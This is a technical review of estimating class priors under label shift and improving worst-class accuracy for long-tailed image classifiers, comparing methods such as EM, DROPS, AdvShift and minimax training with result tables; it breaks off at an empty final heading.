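Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of foxes and dogs gives every image a fox probability of either 80% or 20%, and these probabilities are accurate under the training mix. It then labels 80% of foxes and 20% of dogs as foxes. In a new place where 10% of the animals are foxes, it labels $0.1\times80+0.9\times20=26\%$ of the images as foxes. The team using the network sees only this 26% and wants to recover the true share of 10%.

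The first way to estimate the prior is to invert the confusion matrix. If $p$ is the unknown share of foxes, then $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.26$, so $p$ is 10%. With many classes, let $q$ be the list of predicted shares, $\pi$ the list of true shares, and $C$ the matrix whose entry $C_{jk}$ is the share of class $k$'s images that the model labels $j$. Then $q=C\pi$, so the estimated prior is $\pi=C^{-1}q$.

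The second way is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between correcting the probabilities and updating the prior. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, credit this use of it to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the new prior, such as the training prior.
2. Correct each image's probabilities for the current guess, using the Bayes formula.
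3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the images. The result is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the fox example, the guess starts at 50%, falls to 36%, 27% and 22% in the first three rounds, and eventually settles at 10%.

EM depends on accurate probabilities. If an overconfident network gives 95% and 5% where it should give 80% and 20%, EM converges to 23%, close to the raw count. Inverting the confusion matrix still gives 10%, because it uses only the predicted labels.

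But the confusion matrix may not give a usable estimate of $p$ when the network does badly on a class. If the network labelled 25% of foxes and 20% of dogs as foxes, solving for $p$ would require dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.6, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share of fox labels would move the estimate by 20 points. If the network never used the label "fox", the matrix would have a row of zeros and no inverse.

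*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 and proposed a third. Its method first accepts the network's most confident predictions and counts their labels. It then corrects the remaining predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, using the running count and adding each corrected label to it. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares, multiplied by 1,000, over 50 very uneven random class mixes. Temperature scaling calibrates the network by dividing all scores by one number, while vector scaling gives each class its own scale and offset. Both used 2,500 labelled validation images.

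| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | | |
| Confusion matrix, with regularisation | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.1 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The confusion matrix gives the best estimate of the three corrected methods when no calibration is used, but by far the worst with vector scaling. The choice of calibration matters much more here than the choice between EM and the newer method.

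The paper also used the estimates to correct the classifier. On the very uneven mixes, accuracy rose slightly but average recall over classes fell significantly. On milder mixes, accuracy barely changed. The paper concludes that current ways of adapting a classifier are not consistently effective. The fall in recall, however, is expected from Bayes' rule, since the most accurate classifier for a very uneven mix neglects its rare classes. A team that wants to protect rare classes shouldn't correct for a mix in which those classes hardly appear, even if its estimate of the mix is accurate.

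Estimation is harder when the training set is long-tailed. Ye and colleagues found that errors grow as the classifier gets less accurate and as the new mix moves further from the training mix. Their remedy, in its simplest form, pulls each EM update towards a uniform mix:

$$\pi_j=\lambda\times(\text{average corrected probability of class } j)+\frac{1-\lambda}{m} .$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, each class's estimated share is at least a tenth of a uniform share, so the estimate cannot drop to zero for a class that the network seldom predicts.

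Wei, Mao and colleagues, who also work with long-tailed training sets, replace the confusion matrix with a small neural network. They draw many subsets of the training data with known class mixes and train the network to predict each mix from the classifier's average scores. They found that methods designed for long-tailed data inflate the scores of tail classes, which distorts the estimate. To reduce this, they set the smallest scores for each test image to zero before estimating the test set's mix.

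### How DROPS chooses its correction

Logit adjustment is designed for a single class mix, while DROPS, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, is designed for the worst mix within a distance $\delta$ of the uniform one. Like logit adjustment, DROPS leaves the network unchanged and rescales its probabilities, with one factor per class.

For any fixed mix $g$, the classifier with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes correction for $g$. The expected loss is linear in $g$ and convex in the classifier's outputs, so a standard minimax theorem implies that the classifier with the lowest worst-case expected loss over mixes is the Bayes correction for one particular mix $g^*$. Finding that classifier therefore reduces to finding the $m$ numbers that make up $g^*$.

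DROPS finds them through a game between the classifier and an opponent who picks the class mix. It needs the network's probabilities $\hat\eta_y(x)$ on a labelled validation set, each class's share $\pi_y$ of the training data, and a chosen $\delta$. Each round has three steps.

1. **The multiplier.** The number $\lambda$ controls how close the class weights $g$ must stay to the uniform mix $u$. DROPS updates it with a step size $\eta_\lambda$:
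$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta_\lambda\bigl(\delta-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,u)\bigr).$$
If the weights are too far from uniform, $\lambda$ rises. If they are within the limit, it falls.
2. **The class weights.** DROPS measures the current loss $\hat\ell_i$ on each class's validation images and sets
$$g_i\propto u_i\,e^{\hat\ell_i/\lambda},$$
which is the earlier formula for the worst prior with losses in place of accuracies.
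3. **The predictions.** It applies the Bayes correction for these weights to the original probabilities:
$$f_y(x)\propto\frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\,\hat\eta_y(x).$$

The new predictions change the losses, and the next round starts from there. At the end, DROPS averages the predictions from all rounds.

In an example round, classes A, B and C have training shares of 80, 15 and 5% and current losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.5$, the second step gives them weights of 20, 25 and 55%. The third step multiplies the network's probabilities by 0.25, 1.6 and 11. This raises class C's probability relative to class A's by a factor of about 43, compared with 16 under ordinary logit adjustment. The divergence of these weights from uniform is only 0.10, so if $\delta$ is 0.5, the next round lowers $\lambda$ and allows more uneven weights.

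DROPS bases its weights on measured losses, so it can also help a common class that is hard to classify. Logit adjustment uses only the class counts, so it always favors rare classes over common ones.

(The paper uses one symbol for the class shares in the training set and in the validation set, which differ in its experiments. The derivation calls for the training shares, since those are the proportions that the network has learned.)

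### Results on long-tailed CIFAR

Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100-LT with five random seeds. These are the average results at an imbalance ratio of 100:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Delta-worst-case accuracy, $\delta=1$ | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.96% | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 43.03% | 11.66% | 1.87% |
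| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 43.68% | 14.34% | 3.39% |
| DROPS | 43.20% | 25.58% | 8.61% |
| Standard network, fine-tuned on the validation images | 44.80% | 21.20% | 7.40% |

Compared with post-hoc logit adjustment, DROPS gains 11 points at $\delta=1$ and loses half a point of balanced accuracy. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone worried about a shift, but DROPS still misclassifies more than 90% of the images in its worst class.

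These results are probably better than a practitioner could expect, because the validation set was balanced. It was the last tenth of the original CIFAR training data, with about 50 images per class, while the rarest class had about five training images.

Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the standard network on these validation images (last row of the table). That alone raised worst-class accuracy from zero to 7.40%. DROPS scored 1.2 points higher, but this gap is smaller than the spread between runs for either method, so much of the improvement in the worst class may come simply from having the extra images. DROPS is clearly ahead at $\delta=1$, and fine-tuning is ahead on balanced accuracy. Wei and colleagues didn't test DROPS with a validation set as long-tailed as the training set.

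The choice of $\delta$ during fitting made little difference. Settings from 0.1 to 1.3 gave between 24.3% and 26.2% when tested at $\delta=1$. At $\delta=0.1$, class weights typically differ from uniform by about 45%, which is small next to the hundredfold range of the class counts. Yet that setting was already ten points better than post-hoc logit adjustment. Either a modest adjustment for difficulty has a large effect, or some other difference between the two implementations contributes to the gap.

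On CIFAR-10 at the same ratio, worst-class accuracy was 36.0% with standard training, 63.2% with post-hoc logit adjustment and 71.6% with DROPS. Balanced accuracy rose too, from 69.3% to 77.9% and 80.2%. With ten classes, the smallest still has about 50 training images, so the network has more to work with. (The method's CIFAR-10 scores at $\delta=1$ are the ones that are inconsistent with its other results, so they are left out here.)

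These networks were not especially strong. Before any correction, Bhat and colleagues' standard network had a balanced accuracy of 47.6% on CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100, higher than anything in the table. Bhat and colleagues don't report worst-class accuracy, so it is unclear how much DROPS would raise it in a better-trained network.

### A benchmark where logit adjustment during training wins

Liu, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)*, tested the same methods on photographs of clothing. They collected over a million images from web searches for 12 types of garment, removed about 45% of them as possibly mislabelled, and built versions of the dataset with imbalance ratios of 10, 50 and 100. They trained a ResNet-50 five times with each method.

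| Method | $\delta=1$, ratio 10 | $\delta=1$, ratio 50 | $\delta=1$, ratio 100 | Worst class, ratio 10 | Worst class, ratio 50 | Worst class, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 35.7% | 24.1% | 19.0% | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| DROPS | 58.1% | 47.1% | 43.4% | 50.9% | 36.3% | 32.4% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 56.0% | 53.9% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 43.3% |

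DROPS is slightly ahead of logit adjustment during training at ratio 10. At ratios 50 and 100, logit adjustment is ahead by about 6 to 7 points at $\delta=1$ and by 11 points on the worst class. Logit adjustment also has slightly higher balanced accuracy at every ratio (69.4% against 67.2% at ratio 100). Two of the researchers behind DROPS also co-wrote this benchmark, which makes a result against their own method more credible.

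This comparison leaves out balanced softmax because the benchmark's two figures for it at ratio 100 can't both be right. The benchmark lists its delta-worst-case accuracy as 44.24% at $\delta=1$ and 50.60% at $\delta=\infty$. The second figure is worst-class accuracy, and delta-worst-case accuracy can never be lower than that.

Standard training scored zero here at $\delta=1$. If the distance is KL divergence, as in the DROPS paper, at least five of the 12 classes had zero accuracy. Post-hoc adjustment by class counts recovered only part of the lost accuracy. DROPS also rescales each class by one number, but its balanced accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 49.6% for the count-based adjustment. If both methods started from the same standard network, as they did on CIFAR, the class counts must have been a poor guide to how much correction each class needed.

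On CIFAR-100-LT, by contrast, logit adjustment during training had a worst-class accuracy of only 1.9%. The amount of data may explain the difference. With half a million clothing photographs in 12 classes, even the smallest class probably has hundreds, enough for the network to learn better features from a changed loss. With five images per class, the network has less to learn from, and 50 validation images are more useful by comparison. Neither paper tests this explanation.

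### When the network's probabilities are wrong

The Bayes correction depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier in the two-normal example is overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as they should be. Correcting for equal shares then moves the threshold to 1.15 instead of 0, and accuracy on the rare class reaches 44% instead of 84%. Setting $\alpha=2$ would double the offset and move the threshold to 0. This is one reason to tune $\alpha$, but a single number can't correct a network that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

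Wei, Mao and colleagues prove that the corrected classifier's error on the new class mix exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error in the network's probabilities, with each class weighted by its estimated new share divided by its training share. On CIFAR-100-LT with a uniform target, that weight is about 22 for the smallest class and 0.22 for the largest, so the correction magnifies mistakes about the classes with the fewest training examples. The second term is the error in the estimated prior multiplied by the original network's highest per-class error rate. An inaccurate prior therefore weakens the guarantee more when the network fails on some class.

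The class counts can also misstate the bias that needs correcting. Bhat and colleagues averaged a network's predicted probabilities over the whole training set to get what they call its effective prior. On CIFAR-100-LT with a ratio of 200, the network favoured head classes more strongly than the counts implied, and the other classes correspondingly less. (If training had fully converged, with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and an unpenalised offset for each class, the two would match. The difference presumably comes from regularisation, image augmentation or incomplete training.)

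Replacing the class counts with the effective prior usually makes a small difference. For the standard CIFAR-100-LT network at ratio 100, it raised balanced accuracy from 52.9% to 53.4%. It matters more for networks whose training has already reduced the bias. On CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 200, Bhat and colleagues trained a network further with the adjusted loss and still found a bias. Correcting it raised balanced accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-LT, correcting such networks by class counts lowered accuracy because it removed the same bias twice. These are all balanced accuracies, so they don't show how accuracy on the worst class changed.

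A change in the images undermines the correction in another way. In the fox example, suppose a new camera makes 30% of dogs look like foxes instead of 20%, while foxes look the same as before and still make up 10% of the animals. The network now labels 35% of the images as foxes, and inverting the old confusion matrix gives an estimate of 25%. The correction would then favour foxes too much, when the network is already mistaking more dogs for them.

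### Errors that no per-class offset can repair

Adding a large enough offset to any one class's score raises that class's accuracy to 100%, because the network then gives every image that label. The gain has to be weighed against the number of images from other classes that the network now gets wrong. An offset doesn't change how the network ranks images by their score for that class, so a class that overlaps heavily with its neighbours can only gain accuracy if they lose some.

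Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, give an example with three images and a network trained on many more cats than leopards:

| Image | Network's probability for cat | Network's probability for leopard |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard, clear view | 56% | 44% |
| Leopard, distant and partly hidden | 70% | 30% |
| Cat | 67% | 33% |

No single offset to the leopard's score gets both the second and third images right. The second requires an offset of more than $\ln(70/30)=0.85$, and the third stays right only if the offset is less than $\ln(67/33)=0.71$.

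Their theorem generalises this. Suppose the best possible classifier would rank class $u$ above class $v$ on one image and $v$ above $u$ on a second. If the network's score for $v$ minus its score for $u$ is at least as large on the first image as on the second, no fixed offsets can get both rankings right. This applies to DROPS as much as to logit adjustment, because DROPS's final predictions are close to a fixed rescaling of each class.

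Wang and colleagues therefore add a second correction that depends on the image. For each of the network's ten highest-scoring classes, it uses the gaps in score and rank between that class and the other nine, their relative training frequencies and, on some datasets, their similarity. They fit this correction together with an offset for each class on held-out data, and shrink the offsets towards the average for classes of similar frequency.

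The correction was tested on three long-tailed image benchmarks, counting only images whose true class was among the model's ten highest-scoring classes. "Rare" here means the 80% of classes with the fewest training images.

| Dataset | Method | All images | Rare classes | Frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | No correction | 54.4% | 47.4% | 76.7% |
| | Logit adjustment | 61.5% | 59.5% | 68.1% |
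| | Learned offsets | 61.8% | 59.9% | 67.8% |
| | Learned offsets and pairwise correction | 62.0% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | No correction | 47.0% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| | Logit adjustment | 49.0% | 41.7% | 58.9% |
| | Learned offsets | 48.8% | 41.1% | 59.3% |
| | Learned offsets and pairwise correction | 49.0% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Places-LT | No correction | 44.7% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| | Logit adjustment | 44.5% | 47.9% | 30.4% |
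| | Learned offsets | 45.1% | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| | Learned offsets and pairwise correction | 45.5% | 48.2% | 34.1% |

The pairwise correction raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the learned offsets, so on these photographs, fixed offsets already achieve most of what this kind of reranking can. Accuracy rises by about a point on rare classes and falls by one to three points on frequent ones. The correction produced a slightly larger gain on a test of diagnosing rare diseases from facial photographs and clinical text, raising accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

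Correcting a network that needs little correction can do harm, as results on Places-LT show. The last layers of the networks for these image benchmarks had already been retrained to reduce the bias, and on Places-LT accuracy was higher on the rare classes than on the frequent ones before any adjustment. Logit adjustment by class counts then lowered accuracy on the frequent classes by 7.5 points and raised it on the rare ones by 1.6. The learned offsets, which come from measured results, mostly avoided this.

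The restriction to the top ten leaves out the network's worst errors, the images whose correct class it ranked below tenth. A class that seldom ranks in the top ten for its own images would have little effect on these averages, and reranking ten candidates can't help when the correct class isn't among them.

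## Does training for the worst class work, and what does it cost?

Training for the worst class can raise that class's accuracy on new images, but usually by less than on the training images, and it often lowers accuracy on common classes. Compared with strong existing methods, the gains range from one extra correct image to about ten percentage points, while balanced accuracy does anything from rising slightly to falling by almost eight points.

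### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

Xu and colleagues proved that a classifier can be the best possible for one weighting of the classes and still have avoidable errors under another, however much data it learns from. Let class 0 be common and class 1 rare, with training shares $p_0$ and $p_1$. Give errors on the two classes weights $q_0$ and $q_1$, scaled so that $q_0p_0+q_1p_1=1$. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability under the training mix that image $x$ belongs to the rare class, the best rule answers "rare" when

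$$\eta(x)>t_q=\frac{q_0}{q_0+q_1}.$$

Suppose a team trains for weights $q$ and then measures the error under different weights $q'$. The excess over the best possible error has two parts. The estimation error comes from learning $\eta$ imperfectly, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The irreducible error comes from using the threshold $t_q$ where $t_{q'}$ would be right. It satisfies

$$\text{irreducible error}\;\le\;(q'_0+q'_1)\,\lvert t_q-t_{q'}\rvert\;P\bigl(\eta(x)\text{ lies between }t_q\text{ and }t_{q'}\bigr).$$

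In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions mixed 99:1, counting every image equally puts the threshold for the label "rare" at 50%. Counting both classes equally means $q_0=0.505$ and $q_1=50$, so the threshold is 1%. An image with a 20% chance of being rare is labeled "common" under the first rule and "rare" under the second.

In the earlier table, the 50% threshold does 29 points worse than the 1% threshold on an even mix. Each threshold is the best rule for its own weighting, so the whole difference is irreducible. The 1% threshold also gives the highest possible worst-class accuracy here, so maximizing worst-class accuracy lowers overall accuracy on the training mix by 15 points.

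The increase in balanced error depends on how many images fall between the thresholds. With means of −3 and +3 instead of −1 and +1, the 50% threshold adds only half a percentage point. The bound is very loose. It gives about 4 for the overlapping classes, although an error rate can't exceed 1, so it is better for understanding the trade-off than for predicting its size.

Heavy weights also make the estimation error harder to control. Xu and colleagues' bound on the excess error of a correctly weighted classifier grows in proportion to $q_0+q_1$, which is 2 for standard weights and 50.5 for balanced ones. Giving more weight to a class with few images also magnifies the effect of anything the classifier has learned incorrectly about that class.

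### AdvShift trains against a changing prior

If no single weighting is clearly right, one can train against the worst weighting in a set. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvShift, looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g:\;D(g,p)\le\delta}\;\sum_i g_i\,L_i(\theta),$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on class $i$, $p$ is the training prior and $D$ is a KL divergence. Each step draws an ordinary batch of images, multiplies the loss on each image of class $i$ by $g_i/p_i$, and updates the network. It then raises $g_i$ for classes with high losses and lowers it for the others. If $g$ has moved further than $\delta$ from the training prior, the update also pulls it back.

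Zhang and colleagues cap each loss at 2 when updating the prior, because the update depends exponentially on noisy losses. They also add a small constant to keep every class's share away from zero.

They tuned each method separately and used it to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times. They then computed the error under the worst class mix within various distances of the training prior. At large distances, AdvShift lowered this error by about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on the validation images. A network can lower its training loss on a hard class by fitting the particular images it has seen, without learning much that applies to new ones.

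The gain of 2.5 points is small but probably real. A prior at a KL distance of 3 from a uniform one over 1,000 classes spreads its weight over the equivalent of about 50 classes. With 50 validation images each, that is 2,500 images, which gives each network's accuracy a standard error of a point or slightly more. The difference between the two networks should be more precise because they are tested on the same images. However, ImageNet is almost balanced, so this experiment shows an effect on hard classes rather than rare ones.

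AdvShift worked best with a modest limit of $\delta=0.1$. The method soon gave a small fraction of the classes almost twice the average weight. Larger limits made training unstable and widened the gap between training and validation results.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training with fixed weights, taken from the priors that were worst for the standard network. This did not reduce error on the hard classes by a similar amount, and it made the network much worse on easy ones. They suggest that a network underfits if training emphasizes difficult patterns from the start.

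### Why weights can lose their effect

Weighting the loss can also fail because a large network can fit the training images of every class at once. Cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. If the network gives 99.99% to the correct label of every training image, the loss on each is about 0.0001. A class weight of 100 raises that only to about 0.01.

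Weights matter when a model can't fit every training image, because they determine which errors add least to the loss. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss under any weighting. The weights can still affect which features it learns during training, but they no longer determine where the boundary between two classes should lie on new images.

An offset inside the loss has a more direct effect, as Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, explain. With logit adjustment at an imbalance ratio of 100, a tail image's correct score must exceed the largest class's score by $\ln 100$, or 4.6, just for the loss to treat the two classes as equally likely. This margin moves the boundary away from the tail class. (In principle, scores that kept growing would eventually make any fixed offset unimportant, but training normally stops well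 before then.)

In reported results on CIFAR-10-LT with a class-imbalance ratio of 100, weighting each class's loss by the inverse of its size raised worst-class accuracy from 35.6% to 40.4%, and logit adjustment raised it to 56.0%. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% with standard training, 66.5% with the weighted loss and 74.3% with logit adjustment.

### Minimax training with very few images

Choi and Seo designed a method to maximise worst-class accuracy. It alternates between training a network for a target prior $g$ and moving that prior towards the classes the network gets wrong. One difference from AdvShift is that it adds an offset of $\tau\ln(p_i/g_i)$ to each class's score in the loss instead of weighting the loss. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the offset.

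The second difference is in how the prior moves. AdvShift needs a reasonable estimate of each class's loss, which is hard to get from a few images. Choi and Seo use only a list of the $M$ classes with the most errors:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g+0.01\,(u_M-g),$$

where $u_M$ gives each listed class a share of $1/M$ and every other class zero. They chose $M$ between 1 and 10, depending on the dataset.

A network's errors on images it has already fitted say little about new images, so the method divides the training data:

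1. It sets aside a fifth of each class and trains on the rest for five epochs (passes through the data), with the target prior equal to the training prior.
2. For the next 295 epochs, it keeps training on the same four-fifths and uses the remaining fifth to find the worst classes and update the prior.
3. It fixes the prior and trains on all the data for another 30 epochs.

Choi and Seo calculate that, with ten classes, 16 images per class are enough for the truly worst class to be among the three lowest more than 99% of the time. In the two experiments below, their smallest classes have only 10 images set aside, and one experiment has 100 classes to search, so errors in the list must be more common.

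In the first experiment, five CIFAR-10 classes have 50 training images each and the other five have 5,000. The second uses CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, so its smallest class has 50 images. The figures are averages over five runs. LDAM, from Cao and colleagues, requires larger margins for rarer classes, and the version tested here also reweights the loss late in training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100, worst class | CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy |
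|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.2% | 56.8% | 9.8% | 49.9% |
| Weighted loss | 6.1% | 58.2% | 6.6% | 48.8% |
| LDAM | 8.3% | 60.9% | 5.0% | 53.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 41.7% | 72.2% | 16.8% | 50.8% |
| Older minimax method | 27.4% | 64.5% | 9.8% | 36.8% |
| Choi and Seo's minimax method | 51.5% | 65.9% | 19.2% | 43.1% |

The older method combines a weighted loss with an exponential update of the prior. Replacing only the loss with the offset raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.4% to 43.7%, and replacing the update as well raised it to 51.5%. Replacing only the update lowered it to 25.0%. On CIFAR-100, however, the same change raised worst-class accuracy from 9.8% to 13.4%, and it improved on the older method in six of the eight settings Choi and Seo tested.

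On CIFAR-10, the new method beats logit adjustment by almost 10 points on the worst class. This lead is convincing because each class has 1,000 test images and the standard deviation between runs was about 4 points for both methods. On CIFAR-100, the lead is 2.4 points, or between two and three of a class's 100 test images. All five runs share the same test images, so this lead is uncertain. The new method is clearly less accurate overall on CIFAR-100, where it gets about 770 more of the 10,000 test images wrong than logit adjustment does.

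Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each class is in use. Suppose that the same class is worst for both methods and that its share grows while the others stay equally common. That class would need to make up about 45% of all images on CIFAR-10, or about 77% on CIFAR-100, before the minimax network was more accurate overall. A mix that favoured several weak classes at once could reach the break-even point with a smaller shift.

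The minimax method also helps less when rare classes have plenty of images. On CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 10, where the smallest class has 500 images, LDAM had a worst-class accuracy of 76.9% and the minimax method 74.5%. LDAM was also nearly five points ahead on balanced accuracy.

### The cost to common classes

The accuracy of individual classes shows where the loss falls. Choi and Seo give these figures for a standard network and a minimax network trained on the same uneven version of CIFAR-10:

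| Class | Training images | Standard training | Minimax training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 50 | 25% | 62.0% |
| Car | 50 | 33% | 79.9% |
| Bird | 50 | 14% | 63.8% |
| Cat | 50 | 4% | 65.0% |
| Deer | 50 | 11% | 50.7% |
| Dog | 5,000 | 94% | 59.4% |
| Frog | 5,000 | 97% | 64.6% |
| Horse | 5,000 | 95% | 71.3% |
| Ship | 5,000 | 98% | 75.5% |
| Truck | 5,000 | 97% | 75.0% |

The five rare classes gain 47 points on average and the five common ones lose 27. The dog class loses the most, and the cat class, which is easily confused with it, gains the most. The classifier with standard training had probably labeled most images that could be either as dogs.

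If the test images had the same proportions as the training images, overall accuracy would fall from about 95% to 69%. That would be a bad tradeoff for a photo-sorting program, but it might be acceptable if the five rare classes were dangerous faults and the program were used only to select images for a person to check.

### Penalising confusion between classes

Zhu and colleagues' Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer (CAR) adds a penalty based on the confusion matrix to the ordinary training loss. Let $C$ be the matrix whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$'s images that the network labels $i$, with zeros on the diagonal. Column $j$ then sums to the class's error, $e_j$. Each class has a weight $\lambda_j$, which is larger for rarer classes, and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of these weights.

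Their theorem says that, with high probability, every class satisfies

$$e_j\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda_j}\max_k\lambda_k e_k\;\le\;\frac{\nu}{\lambda_j}\bigl\lVert\hat C_\gamma\Lambda\bigr\rVert_2+\mathcal{E}.$$

The first inequality means that no class's weighted error is larger than the largest one. In the second, $\nu$ is a constant that depends on the number of classes. $\hat C_\gamma$ is the confusion matrix on the training images, where an image counts as wrong unless the score for its correct class exceeds every other score by more than a margin $\gamma$. The double bars denote the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.

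The last term allows for the difference between training and new images. With $m$ classes and $n_{\min}$ training images in the smallest one,

$$\mathcal{E}=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{(n_{\min}-8m)\,\gamma^2}\Bigl[\Psi+\ln\frac{L\,n_{\min}}{\varepsilon}\Bigr]}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\Psi$ grows with the size of the network and its weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails. In words, the error on new images is limited if confusion on the training images is low, the network isn't too complex and even the smallest class has many images.

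The formula makes sense only if $n_{\min}$ is greater than $8m$. With 100 classes, that means more than 800 images in the smallest class. The smallest class has 5 images in CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, and 500 in the original CIFAR-100. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee on Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks, although it may still be useful for designing a penalty.

The spectral norm is larger when classes share a pattern of errors. If ten tail classes each lose 40% of their images to the same head class, the unweighted norm is $0.4\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.26. If each loses 40% to a different class, it is 0.4. The ten classes have the same error rates in both cases, but the penalty is about three times as large in the first.

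The class weights favor rare classes only slightly. At the setting that Zhu and colleagues recommend, they are $\lambda_j=1/\sqrt{p_j+0.2}$, where $p_j$ is class $j$'s share of the training data. On CIFAR-100-LT they range from 2.02 for the largest class to 2.23 for the smallest. Removing the weights lowered overall accuracy from 51.9% to 49.6%, but it also cut the whole penalty to less than half its former strength, so the drop doesn't show that rare classes needed extra weight.

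CAR raised accuracy on the worst class in tests with a small vision transformer. The ImageNet-LT results here are for an imbalance ratio of 100 instead of the usual 256. LOS, the strongest earlier method on that dataset, retrains the last layer with heavily smoothed labels. ConCutMix creates extra training images by combining parts of existing ones.

| Method on ImageNet-LT | Worst class, training | Worst class, test | Head classes, test | Tail classes, test | Overall, test |
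|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOS | 93.7% | 10% | 70.8% | 32.7% | 56.2% |
| CAR | 94.2% | 18% | 67.0% | 35.8% | 57.5% |
| CAR and ConCutMix | 94.9% | 22% | 69.6% | 38.1% | 60.1% |

CAR lowers head-class accuracy by 3.8 points compared with LOS, and ConCutMix restores most of the loss. On CIFAR-100-LT, CAR's head-class accuracy is 65.4%, compared with 68.2% for standard training. (LOS makes a doubtful comparison on that dataset, because the paper prints exactly the same accuracies for it as for another method, BBN.)

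Even with CAR, the worst class remains far below its training accuracy. With 50 test images per class, the rise from 10% to 18% is four images, with a standard error of about 7 points. The rise from 8% to 14% on CIFAR-100-LT is six images out of 100, with a standard error of about 4 points. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. CAR probably helps weak classes, because the worst class improves on both datasets and the tail averages also rise, but the worst-class figures are a poor measure of how much it helps.

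### A loss based on the geometric mean

Du and Wu's method leaves the trained features alone. It replaces the last layer of an existing network and trains the new one with a loss based on the geometric mean of the per-class accuracies:

$$L_{\mathrm{GM}}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\bar p_i .$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the average probability the network gives to the correct label for the images of class $i$ in the current batch. It replaces accuracy, which changes in jumps and so can't be optimized by gradient descent. Because of the logarithm, raising $\bar p_i$ from 5% to 10% lowers the loss as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The probabilities include the class-size offset of balanced softmax.

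An optional second step averages the probabilities from the old and new last layers. The old layer is usually better on common classes and the new one on rare classes. Both use the same features, so averaging adds almost no computation.

Du and Wu applied the method to PaCo, the most accurate of the earlier methods they tested on CIFAR-100-LT:

| Method | CIFAR-100-LT, mean | CIFAR-100-LT, worst class | ImageNet-LT, mean | ImageNet-LT, worst class |
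|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCo | 51.24% | 5% | 58.53% | 0% |
| PaCo with new last layer | 50.53% | 9% | 55.57% | 2% |
| PaCo with both layers averaged | 49.82% | 15% | 57.22% | 2% |

On CIFAR-100-LT, worst-class accuracy rises from PaCo's 5% to 15%, a gain of ten correct images out of 100, while the network gets 142 fewer images right out of all 10,000. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a class with a true accuracy of 5% would score 15% or more only about once in 7,000 tests. But if PaCo's 5% was partly bad luck and the true accuracy was 10%, a score of 15% or more would occur about 7% of the time, so the true gain could be well below ten points.

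The result also depends on temperature scaling, which controls how confident each layer's predictions are before they are averaged. Du and Wu used the default setting for both layers. Of the seven combinations they tried, four gave a worst-class accuracy of 15%, but making the new layer's predictions less confident reduced it to as little as 5%.

On ImageNet-LT, the change from 0% to 2% is one image out of 50. The harmonic mean rose much more, from 21.8% to 44.8%, but a few images may account for much of that increase. PaCo's published averages suggest that about two classes had zero accuracy. Du and Wu substitute a tiny value for zero when they compute the harmonic mean, so one correct image in each of those classes would have raised PaCo's harmonic mean to about 37%.

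The offset seems to improve worst-class accuracy more than the geometric mean does. Du and Wu retrained the last layer of a standard network on CIFAR-100-LT, starting from a worst-class accuracy of zero. Retraining with ordinary balanced softmax raised it to 4%, and the geometric-mean loss with the same offset raised it to 6%. Without the offset, the geometric-mean loss left it at zero.

The first two differ only slightly because half of the classes have fewer than 50 training images, so a batch of 128 usually contains at most one image of each. For a single image, the logarithm of the average is the ordinary loss. The main change is therefore that a common class with six images in the batch counts once instead of six times.

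### What the last layer can recover

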